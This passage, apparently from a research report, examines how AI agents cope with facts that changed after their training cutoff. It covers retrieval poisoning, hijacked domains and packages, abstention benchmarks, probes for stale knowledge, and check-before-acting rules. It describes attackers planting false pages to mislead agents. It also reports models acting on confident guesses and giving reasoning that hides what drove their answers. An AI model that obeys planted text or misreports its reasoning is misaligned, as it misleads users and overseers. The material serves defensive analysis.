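Retrieval can correct an agent's outdated beliefs, but it also lets an attacker tell the agent that something has changed when it hasn't. Suppose the relevant fact has changed in a share *c* of tasks, search reveals a share *f* of those changes, and false documents mislead the agent in a share *a* of all tasks. The error rate is *c* without retrieval and *c*(1 − *f*) + *a* with it, so retrieval reduces errors as long as *a* is less than *cf*. If *c* is 20% and *f* is 75%, false documents would have to mislead the agent in 15% of all tasks to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely in ordinary use, so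 retrieval is usually worth having.

An attacker, however, cares about one kind of task, not average performance. If the agent relies on memory, the attacker needs an existing error to exploit, such as the agent's trust in a domain that has since been abandoned. If the agent searches, the attacker can publish a page about an invented change, choosing both the subject and the timing. The same page can also mislead agents built on different companies' models.

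Retrieval makes repair easier, though. A website can delete a false page, or a search company can stop showing it, which protects every agent that searches afterwards. Nobody can remove an outdated address as quickly from the weights of a million running copies. A search can also leave a record of the pages the agent read, so an investigator can find out what misled it.

Restricting an agent to a short list of trusted sources gives attackers fewer opportunities, but Park and colleagues note that it also makes the agent less useful. Such a list works well for Log4Shell, which many reliable sources describe. But the trusted sources may not yet cover a flaw published this morning, which is also too recent to be in the agent's training data.

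### Changing the weights instead

A developer can avoid some of these problems by continuing to train the model on recent text, which puts new facts into the weights but risks catastrophic forgetting. Shah and colleagues review ways to limit forgetting in retrieval models. Mixing old examples with new ones worked better than mathematical limits on how far the weights may move. Training strictly in date order made one group of models worse on older material, while shuffling everything removed the order of events. Training in date order while repeating a varied sample of older examples worked best.

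Continued training creates a further problem for an embedding model, because new weights give every document a new vector. The developer must either recalculate the whole index, which may hold billions of documents, or estimate how the vectors have changed and adjust each query to fit the old ones.

Continued training moves the cutoff but doesn't remove it. If a developer updated a model every month and spent a further month testing each update, the model's knowledge would be six weeks old halfway between updates. Among facts that change four times a year, such as the latest version of an actively developed software library, about 39% would be wrong (1 − e^(−4 × 0.125)). Vu and colleagues make the same point with stock prices, which change too fast for any training schedule. New training text can also include an attacker's pages, and a falsehood is harder to remove from a model's weights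 than from a search index.

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. It takes less computation than training and suits an isolated fact, such as a new chief executive. But real changes often come in groups. Phan and Nguyen's table of the Vietnamese reform has 10,566 pairs of old and new wards, and a model doesn't learn any of them by learning that there are now 34 provinces. Researchers therefore test whether an edit also updates the facts that follow from it. Phan and Nguyen note that many of these tests use invented changes, and that even the tests that use real changes insert each one as a separate fact.

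Editing also requires someone to know that a fact has changed and that the model has it wrong. A developer might edit the model to reflect a new head of state, but is unlikely to do so for a small supplier's new bank account. The supplier's customers couldn't make the edit themselves unless they had access to the model's weights.

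## Whether models recognise what they do not know

An agent could limit the damage from outdated memory if it recognised which of its memories to doubt, because it could then search, ask a person or decline to act. It would need an internal signal that something is unknown, and it would have to act on that signal. Researchers have found such signals for unfamiliar names, but models often answer anyway.

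### Signals for known and unknown names

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, broke down the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features responded to athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could answer questions about, and others responded to names it knew nothing about. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name features, the model refused questions about names it knew, and when they strengthened the known-name features, it invented facts about names it didn't know.

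Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seems to decline by default, unless features for a known name suppress that response. It therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declines the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he hadn't written.

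Both studies inferred what a model knew from its answers. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) instead compared names with the training text of the Pythia models, which learned only from the Pile, a collection that researchers can search. They took statements based on Wikipedia, such as where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born, and had a language model replace the names with similar-sounding invented ones. The median real name appeared in the Pile between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of statement, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

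They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell real names from invented ones. In models with more than two billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Invented names are only stand-ins for the names of real post-cutoff entities, which may consist of common words or resemble names the model knows. The probe might also have learned what made-up names look like, although the researchers matched the invented names to the originals to make this harder.

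### From the signal to the answer

A model that doesn't know where someone was born could still truthfully complete a sentence about their birthplace with something vague, such as "his home country". Srinivas and colleagues found that the Pythia models overwhelmingly named a specific place, whether the person was real or invented. All but the smallest models preferred a specific completion even when it was wrong and the general ones were correct. But Pythia models have had no post-training, so nobody had trained them to decline.

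Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models that had gone through post-training, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers listed the tokens that begin an admission of ignorance and computed

Δ = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score of a token on the list).

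A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it reflected whether an answer was available. But Δ was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

To find which parts of a model produce this decision, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open every gate and then to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up a median of 5% of the model. Those in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers pushed it away from answering, often too weakly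 to change the outcome.

Turning up the later components, even to 1,000 times their normal strength, barely reduced the number of unsupported answers. A small classifier trained on the activity of the whole circuit did better, improving decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cutting needless refusals by three-fifths. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

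The unanswerable questions in this study had no definite answer, or came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. A question about the address of a supplier that has moved is different, because the model has an answer that used to be right.

### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline or qualify. Some of these lacked essential details, others rested on false assumptions, and others had answers that might have gone out of date. Making a model larger hardly helped, and the Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 8 billion.

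Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining to answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Abstention also fell in the Tülu 3 family after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. An agent's log would show that doubt, but the agent might still make the payment it was unsure about. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped.

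Kirichenko and colleagues tested outdated knowledge with questions, taken from Vu and colleagues, whose answers had changed since the newest model's cutoff. On these questions, models that answered more accurately tended to abstain less often when they should have abstained. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The language model that graded abstentions agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little.

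*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates failure to recognise a subject from errors about its details. The study asked 25 models for short descriptions of subjects chosen at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each description had to include three particular facts. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Declined | Described the wrong thing | Got a requested fact wrong |
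|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 1% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% |

(The third column is a share of the attempted answers. The last is a share of the facts requested in answers that described the right thing.)

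Better models are much less likely to mistake the subject, with the share of answers about the wrong thing falling from 55% among small models to 12% among large commercial ones. Errors of detail fell much less, and about 40% of the better models' answers contained exactly one wrong fact. A user who sees that the description is broadly right has little reason to suspect that error.

Newer models can be far more cautious. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on it, 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, 4% each. The hallucination rate is roughly the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer more often. In earlier Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B,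 a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

### What familiarity cannot reveal

A signal computed from a model's activations can at best indicate that a fact was likely to change, not that it did. Suppose a supplier's web domain appeared thousands of times in the model's training data and the supplier then let it lapse. The lapse doesn't change the model's weights, so the same request produces the same activations as before, and any signal computed from them is also the same.

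Familiarity indicates even less, because it depends on how much the model has read about something, and famous companies and popular packages change hands too. If recognising a name makes a model less likely to decline to answer, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model may be least cautious about the names it has seen most often.

This argument gives a prediction for each of the four ways in which a model's memory can come apart from the world.

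| What happened after the cutoff | Would a familiarity signal catch it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A payroll start-up opened | Often, unless its name resembles a known one | Probes tell real names from invented ones |
| A supplier replaced its chief executive | No | Confidence signals fail on changes of office-holder and owner |
| A supplier abandoned its domain | No | Inferred from the row above |
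| Attackers hijacked a popular package | No | Inferred from the same result |

Li and Gao's self-check only about halved the share of invented package names, even though such names should look unfamiliar to a model. This may be because models tend to invent names that resemble those they know.

An attacker who understands this would avoid names unfamiliar to the model and look for familiar ones that have changed. For the same reason, a system that searches only when the model seems unsure will skip many of the searches it most needs.

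### Estimating which facts have changed

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tests the prediction about stale facts directly. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions from dated histories of heads of government, sports coaches, chairpersons and company owners, and put them to six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as changed if the person or company that held the role at a model's cutoff no longer held it in April 2026. In the main test, every question asked about a year after the cutoff, so that the year would not reveal the answer.

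Eleven existing methods for detecting errors or uncertainty had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, about as good as guessing. One of them samples several answers and checks whether they disagree, but a model that has learned a former coach's name will give it every time, which makes the answer look reliable. Some answers named a person who had left a post before the cutoff, and the post had since changed hands again. Of these answers, 31% were more confident than the typical correct answer.

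The researchers then trained a linear probe to recognise changed facts, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93. This seems to conflict with the argument that a model can't register what happened after its training. Some of the changes may have been in the training data, since, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out, developers don't guarantee the stated cutoff. But this explanation doesn't seem to fit Mistral 7B, the model on which the probe worked best, because its assumed cutoff was September 2023, the month of its release.

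More likely, the probe makes a kind of forecast. A football coach who had been in the job for three years at the cutoff has probably left by now, and a model's activations may contain enough about the coach and the club to support that guess. The formula introduced earlier, 1 − e^(−λ*t*), supports this explanation. With λ taken from how often each post changed hands before the cutoff, the formula scored 0.71 without access to the model, better than every method based on confidence. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so it used more than the rate of past changes.

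The researchers also simulated an agent that can afford to check only a fifth of its answers.

| How the agent chooses what to check | Changed facts it catches |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement between sampled answers | 24% |
| A probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first token | 45% |
| The fact's history of changes | 49% |
| A probe trained to detect changed facts | 63% |

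Uncertainty about the first token did better here than in the main test, so confidence is of some help in choosing what to check. Even the best method missed more than a third of the changes, although the simulation assumed that every check returned the right answer.

A forecast also works best on facts that change regularly. For posts that had never changed hands before the cutoff, the formula was no better than guessing and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78. Domain lapses and package hijackings are usually unexpected first changes like these. The probe also did worst on company ownership, the closest of the four subjects to a domain changing hands.

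The study suggests that models store this information without using it when they answer, but the evidence for that is weaker. Few answers changed when the researchers removed a pattern from the activations, but it was a different pattern from the one the probe reads.

### What models know about their own cutoffs

An agent could discount its memories by age if its model knew when its knowledge ended. Asking the model for that date is unreliable, because the answer may come from post-training, as the OLMo2 models' answers about the current year did. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models claim to know with what they can answer. Its questions covered 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

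In one version, a model picked the right value from a few options. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would then be right about 27% of the time.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
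|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

(The claims cover all the questions, including those left out of the other two columns.)

GPT-5 too often denies knowing a value, so an agent that treats a denial as a reason to search would run some unnecessary searches. An agent built on the Qwen models would often act on a guess, because they claimed to know about 70% of the values while answering little better than chance.

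The models also differed in how closely the knowledge they claimed matched the knowledge they had. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it claimed knowledge until early 2023. For GPT-4o, the gap between knowledge and claims was either one quarter or six, depending on where the researchers set the threshold, so these dates are approximate. They also apply only to precise financial figures, which a model may forget or never learn even when its training data included plenty of news from the same period.

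GPT-5 did not claim to know any of the 231 facts that came after its knowledge cutoff, which is consistent with the earlier finding that refusals rise for recent events. However, every question named a month, so the model could have compared that month with the date it had learned as its cutoff, without recognising that it lacked the fact itself. A request to pay a supplier names no month to compare, and the model's memory of the supplier's address carries no date either.

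### Telling a model to set its knowledge aside

Someone who distrusts an agent's memory might instruct it to disregard what it learned in training. Researchers have tried something similar when testing how well models forecast past events. They tell a model to use only what was known by a certain date, as if the outcomes were still unknown.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can disregard what they know. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after every model's cutoff. The models did much better on the first group, whose outcomes they could have read about. The instruction should have closed this gap, but it removed only 48% of it. It removed 91% of the gap for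 business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because models have read so much about elections.

The later questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. But on questions that were new to both models, they did about equally well.

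Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem. Reasoning models left out anything from after the date in 98.8% of their reasoning, yet they benefited more from knowledge of later events than the other models did. Qian and colleagues found the same mismatch between what a model said and how it performed. When they told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

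The models in these experiments were told to suppress correct memories, and nobody measured the effect with outdated ones, such as a supplier's old bank details. If the result carries over, telling an agent to ignore remembered details would change its explanation of a choice more than the choice itself, so an investigator who found no mention of memory in the agent's reasoning couldn't conclude that memory played no part.

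### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is greater than zero only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct one gains, *c* is 9 and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. An ordinary accuracy score sets *c* to 0, so guessing can only raise the score. This may be one reason why rewarding correct answers makes models abstain less. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, so *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A model tuned for that score would answer at 60% confidence and gain 0.2 points on average. At *c* = 9, which is still low for a bank transfer, the same answer would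 lose 3 points on average.

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Developers publish little about calibration. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026), the GPT-4 report was the last on a major release to include calibration curves. Studies by outside researchers don't always cover facts that change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) leaves out claims whose truth changes over time. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares calibration before and after three models' cutoffs, but its questions concern scientific results, not facts that have since changed.

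Even perfect calibration on the training period doesn't last. Suppose a model is 95% confident of a fact and, at its effective cutoff, 95% of such facts are right. With λ as the rate of change, as before, the chance that the answer is still right after *t* years is

*p* = 0.95 × e^(−λ*t*).

The model's confidence stays at 95% because its weights are frozen. The table uses the invented rates of change from earlier and *c* = 9. At the cutoff, answering is worth 0.5 points on average.

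| Kind of fact | Chance of being right after 18 months | Average score for answering | Time until *p* falls below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of a company's head office | 92% | +0.2 | 2.7 years |
| A company's chief executive | 76% | −1.4 | 4 months |
| The person who handles a supplier's invoices | 61% | −2.9 | 2 months |
| Latest version of a busy software library | 0.2% | −9.0 | 5 days |

Claude Fable 5.1 came out two months after the end of its cutoff month. At these rates, a model like it should stop answering from memory about who handles a supplier's invoices after about a week in service. After eighteen months, no level of confidence would justify answering from memory, because even a fact that was certain at the cutoff would have only a 64% chance of still being true.

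These averages matter little when an attacker targets facts that have already changed. A model that saw a supplier's old domain thousands of times in training may well be 99.9% confident of it, in which case raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 99% won't protect the agent.

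## How an agent should treat what appeared after training

An agent that can't tell from memory whether a new name or a reported change is genuine still has to decide whether to pay an invoice or install a package. Its designers can give it one of three defaults: distrust anything unfamiliar, accept what the people in charge report, or look things up before acting.

### The case for each default

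Distrusting what is unfamiliar works best when the agent has a familiar alternative. An agent that needs to fetch web pages loses little by using *requests* instead of a package it has never heard of, and an attacker who registered the new name gains nothing. But the drawbacks of this default grow as a model ages, because more of the names in ordinary use are new to it. It also leads agents to deny real events, as with Maduro's capture, and doesn't protect against a familiar name that has a new owner.

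Accepting what people say makes sense because the operator (the company that sets up the agent) and the user usually know more about their own affairs than the model does, such as which payroll firm they hired last week. Often the agent doesn't need to decide whether a claim is true. Gemini 3 could have edited the newsletter about recent AI news without deciding whether GPT-5 existed. But honest people can pass on false claims. An office manager may forward a fraudulent invoice in good faith, so her request to pay it isn't enough to show that the account number is right.

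Looking things up replaces a guess with evidence, and it is the only one of the three defaults that can detect that a familiar name has changed. However, it takes time, and an attacker may have written the page the agent finds.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic has moved towards having Claude look up current information. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic’s system prompt updates* compares successive versions of Claude's system prompts. In late 2024, Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet never to call events unverified, alleged or inaccurate, presumably to stop it from denying recent news. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stopped telling Claude to mention its cutoff when asked about current news and told it to search automatically instead. An unofficial copy of a later prompt, published by elvec1o in *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, requires Claude to search before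 answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is.

In chats without search, Anthropic tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims it can't verify about events after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page, reproduces the prompt of 9 November, which contains this rule and puts the model's cutoff at the end of May 2026. The prompt of 1 September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page, has the same rule with a June cutoff. In that prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to say so when it can't verify a web address, figure or name, and to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

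In a chat, an assistant can give a neutral answer and the user can look elsewhere. An agent with an unpaid invoice has no neutral option, because it either pays and treats the claim as true or doesn't pay and treats it as false, at least for now. The closest it can get to a neutral answer is to hold the payment and ask someone.

The Opus 5 prompt also contains news that the model can't know from training. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt states these facts and tells Claude to confirm them if asked. Anthropic can update a prompt much faster than a model's weights. The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October lists Fable 5.1 as a current model, and the one from ten days later lists Fable 5.2. But a prompt can also become outdated. The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September lists Haiku 4.5 among the newest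 models, which stopped being true in October.

An attacker could write a fake notice in the same style. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, tells the model to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic. Claude should treat instructions in search results, documents and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It should also be warier of messages that loosen its restrictions than of messages that tighten them.

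OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) reaches a similar result by ranking instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking delegates it to them.

These rules determine who may give the agent orders, but not which statements are true. A web page with no authority can correctly report that a supplier has changed its name, even when a user with full authority believes it hasn't.

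OpenAI asks for extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) asks Claude to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. It also warns against excessive caution, including unnecessary questions during simple tasks.

It is unclear how much of this reaches agents. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts apply only to some chats with web search turned off, and not to the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its own agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The constitution does cover models that customers use through the API.

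### Believing too much and believing too little

Making an agent more skeptical of surprising news makes it harder to deceive with false reports but also leads it to reject more true ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 reports of surprising changes, 950 true and 50 false. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Agent | True reports rejected | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous (rejects 2% of true reports, accepts 80% of false ones) | 19 | 40 |
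| Sceptical (rejects 40%, accepts 10%) | 380 | 5 |
| Checks a good source (rejects 4%, accepts 10%) | 38 | 5 |

Making the agent more sceptical stops it from accepting 35 false reports but makes it reject 361 true ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a false report does more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one. It probably does for a change of bank details, but not for most questions about the news.

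An attacker can change this calculation by sending more false reports. If there were 500 false reports instead of 50, the credulous agent would accept 400 and the sceptical one 50. Scepticism would then be the better policy even if both kinds of error were about equally harmful. An agent that handles email from strangers should therefore be more sceptical than one that reads only its own company's files. Checking a good source reduces both kinds of error, because it gives the agent more information instead of changing how it treats what it already has.

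NewsGuard's audits are consistent with this trade-off. Chatbots repeated more false claims once they stopped declining questions, though their new web access may also have contributed.

### Whether training against planted instructions breeds disbelief

Developers train models to disregard instructions that attackers plant in web pages and tool outputs. That training might also make models doubt true reports from the same sources, but this is conjecture.

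The closest evidence is that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes suspected that messages from YUL, the version-checking tool, were prompt injections. But each message combined a fact (a newer release exists) with a request to use it, which looks a little like an injection. The study also had no comparison with a version of the model that had less training of this kind.

If a model learned to separate information from commands as Anthropic intends, the training should do no harm. The model would ignore an instruction on a web page to install version 7 and still accept that version 7 exists. But if most of the surprising tool outputs in its training were attacks, it could easily learn something cruder, such as that surprising text from a tool is usually an attack.

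Researchers could test this by giving a model true reports of events after its cutoff, with no instructions in them, both before and after such training. If the model rejected more of the reports after the training, that would support the conjecture. Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5, which resists injections far better, wouldn't settle the matter because the two models also have different cutoffs.

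### A rule for deciding when to check

Let *p* be the chance that a name or fact is wrong or hostile, and *L* the loss if the agent acts on it anyway. A check costs *k* and has a chance *d* of revealing the problem. Acting without the check loses *pL* on average. With the check, the average cost is *k* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because some problems get past it. The check is therefore worth making when

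*p* · *d* · *L* > *k*.

Suppose an agent is about to install an unfamiliar package, that one such package in 200 is malicious, and that a malicious one would steal passwords and cost the company £20,000. Looking up the package's registry record costs 2p in computing and reveals 60% of malicious packages. The check therefore prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.6 × £20,000 = £60, which is 3,000 times its cost.

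An engineer could also inspect the package for £50 and would catch 90% of hostile ones. With no other check, the inspection is worth £90. But if the agent has already looked at the registry record and found nothing wrong, *p* has fallen to about 0.2% and the inspection is worth £36, which is less than it costs. So an agent should usually make the cheap checks first.

Passing a check doesn't always mean the agent should proceed. At *p* = 0.2%, the expected loss from installing the package is still about £40. That is acceptable if the package saves a day's work, but not if the agent could write the same few lines itself in a minute. The abstention threshold for answering questions comes from the same kind of comparison.

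The rule also assumes that a check never raises a false alarm. If a genuine package fails the check with probability *f*, and rejecting it costs *F*, the condition becomes

*p* · *d* · *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F*.

With *f* = 5% and *F* = £100, false alarms add about £5 to the cost of the registry check, which is still well below £60.

The model's own confidence is a poor guide to *p*. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A model's confidence also can't reflect that a familiar domain has a new owner since training. It is safer for designers to set a minimum *p* for each kind of action, such as 5% for any change of bank details, however sure the model seems.

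### When the attacker writes the source

Now suppose the agent reads the package's own website instead of the registry record. The attacker wrote the website and made sure nothing on it looks wrong. If *d* falls to 0.0001, the check costs 2p but is worth only 1p, and if *d* is 0, it is worth nothing.

Such a check can also do harm. If the agent takes the attacker's page as confirmation, it will lower *p* to 0.2%, as it would after a genuine check, and skip the engineer's inspection. But the true *p* is still 0.5%, which makes the inspection worth £90.

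So *d* depends on the attacker as well as the check. Reading a supplier's website may expose most careless fraudsters but none who know that agents read it. The agent should set *d* to the chance of exposing an attacker who has prepared for the check. That chance stays well above zero only if the source contains something the attacker can't write or alter.

| Source | What an attacker can't easily alter | How it can still fail |
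|---|---|---|
| Registry record | The date of first publication, which the registry records itself | The attacker registered the name early or bought an old account |
| Signed release | A signature from the key that signed earlier releases | Someone stole the key, or the project is too new to have earlier releases |
| Known contact | A telephone number the company had on file before the claim arrived | The number has changed hands |

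Even within one source, some parts are more trustworthy than others. A package's author writes its description, so only the details the registry supplies count as independent. Reading more pages doesn't help if the attacker wrote them all. To check a suspicious email with a known contact, an agent must take the contact details from the company's records, not from the email or the model's memory, because a number the model recalls may be out of date.

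Anthropic already applies this approach to one subject, over-the-counter medicine for children. In the Opus 5 prompt, it tells Claude to find the label of the product a user asks about and compare it with an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government website. If Claude can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the user to the printed label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

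### Three tasks

The table applies the rule to three tasks that an office or coding agent might meet.

| Task | Proceed | Check | Ask a person | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an unfamiliar package | The company has approved this exact file | The name is new to the agent | The model recalled the name, but the package is newer than the cutoff | The package is missing, or the registry removed it as malware |
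| Pay a supplier with new bank details or a new domain | The supplier has already confirmed the change | The details differ from those on file | Nobody at the supplier can be reached | The supplier denies the change |
| Follow a changed policy | The operator's own instructions contain it | It arrived in an email or document | The official policy doesn't mention it | The policy's owner denies it |

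The registry check is so cheap that an agent should always make it before installing a package. Packages that pass are harder to judge, but the deployer can reduce the loss, *L*, instead of raising *d*. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends running models inside controlled containers, which limit what a program can reach. If a container that holds no passwords cuts the loss from £20,000 to £500, the engineer's inspection is worth only 90p, so the agent can install the package there without asking.

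Payments justify more effort because they are hard to recover. Suppose a supplier emails to say that its £40,000 invoice should go to a new account. If *p* is 5%, a £15 telephone call to the number on file that exposes 95% of frauds prevents an expected loss of £1,900. Visiting the website named in the email is worth nothing as a check. The supplier's old website may be no better, because an attacker who bought its lapsed domain can forward visitors to the new address, which looks exactly like a genuine move.

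At these figures, the call is worth making for any invoice above about £316. An attacker who knew this could send many customers invoices for £300. The agent would also save the new account number and use it for later, larger bills, so *L* should include every payment that would follow. A simpler policy is to confirm every change of bank details, whatever the amount. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they make exceptions where errors are very costly or where flexibility would invite manipulation, and both exceptions apply here.

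When an agent is told that a policy has changed, it needs to establish whether the change was authorised as well as whether the claim is true. Suppose an email says that payments under £10,000 no longer need a second signature. If the agent follows a false email, the company could lose nearly £10,000 several times over, whereas waiting to act on a true one means only that someone signs a few unnecessary forms. The agent should keep to the old rule until it has checked the company's policy page or asked the person responsible.

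An email saying that all payments now need a second signature is different, because the agent can comply at once and check later. Anthropic draws this distinction between loosening and tightening, but the agent has to apply it according to a message's consequences, not how cautious the message sounds. "Pause all software updates until further notice" sounds careful, but it would leave known flaws open to attack. A false report that a supplier is under sanctions could stop payments to an honest firm.

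An agent can check a claim about a law or tax rule on the government's own website, which the attacker usually can't edit. An agent asked to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance could have found the correct figure there.

### When facts change between the check and the action

A check shows how things stood when the agent made it, so the result may no longer hold if something changes before the agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on the subject.

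Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging systems. In 56 of them, a later step assumes that something read in an earlier step hasn't changed. For example, an agent might read an account number in a shared document and then pay that account, even though someone has edited the document in between.

The researchers tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewording the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of steps caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. Fusing two steps into one reduced the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The researchers didn't stage any attacks, so the vulnerability figures count only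 opportunities for one. They also don't explain why most plans counted as vulnerable but only 12% of completed runs did.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents. An agent typically looks at a page, spends several seconds planning, and then clicks. In 14 test cases, five of them on real websites, the page changed between the look and the click. All ten agents failed when a value such as a price changed or when a step expired. Three resisted changes to the layout because they select a button by its identity in the page's code. The others click a position on the screen, where an advertisement may have appeared.

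The researchers then gave one of the agents software that records every relevant change to the page and stops the action if there has been one. The agent had failed all 14 cases without the software, but passed each of them ten times with it. The software reduced the period in which a change could go unnoticed from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. A system prompt warning about page updates made no measurable difference. However, the software might stop the agent repeatedly on a page with constantly changing advertisements.

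Operating systems avoid some of these flaws by keeping a reference to the object they checked instead of looking up its name again. An agent's software can do the same. When it checks a package, it can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and install only a file with that hash. For a payment, it can store the account number that the supplier confirmed by telephone and pay only that account, even if the invoice later shows a different one.

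A knowledge cutoff creates the same kind of gap over a much longer time. An agent that trusts a supplier's domain because it appeared in the model's training data relies on information collected months or years earlier, so attackers don't need split-second timing to exploit the gap.

### Who should do what

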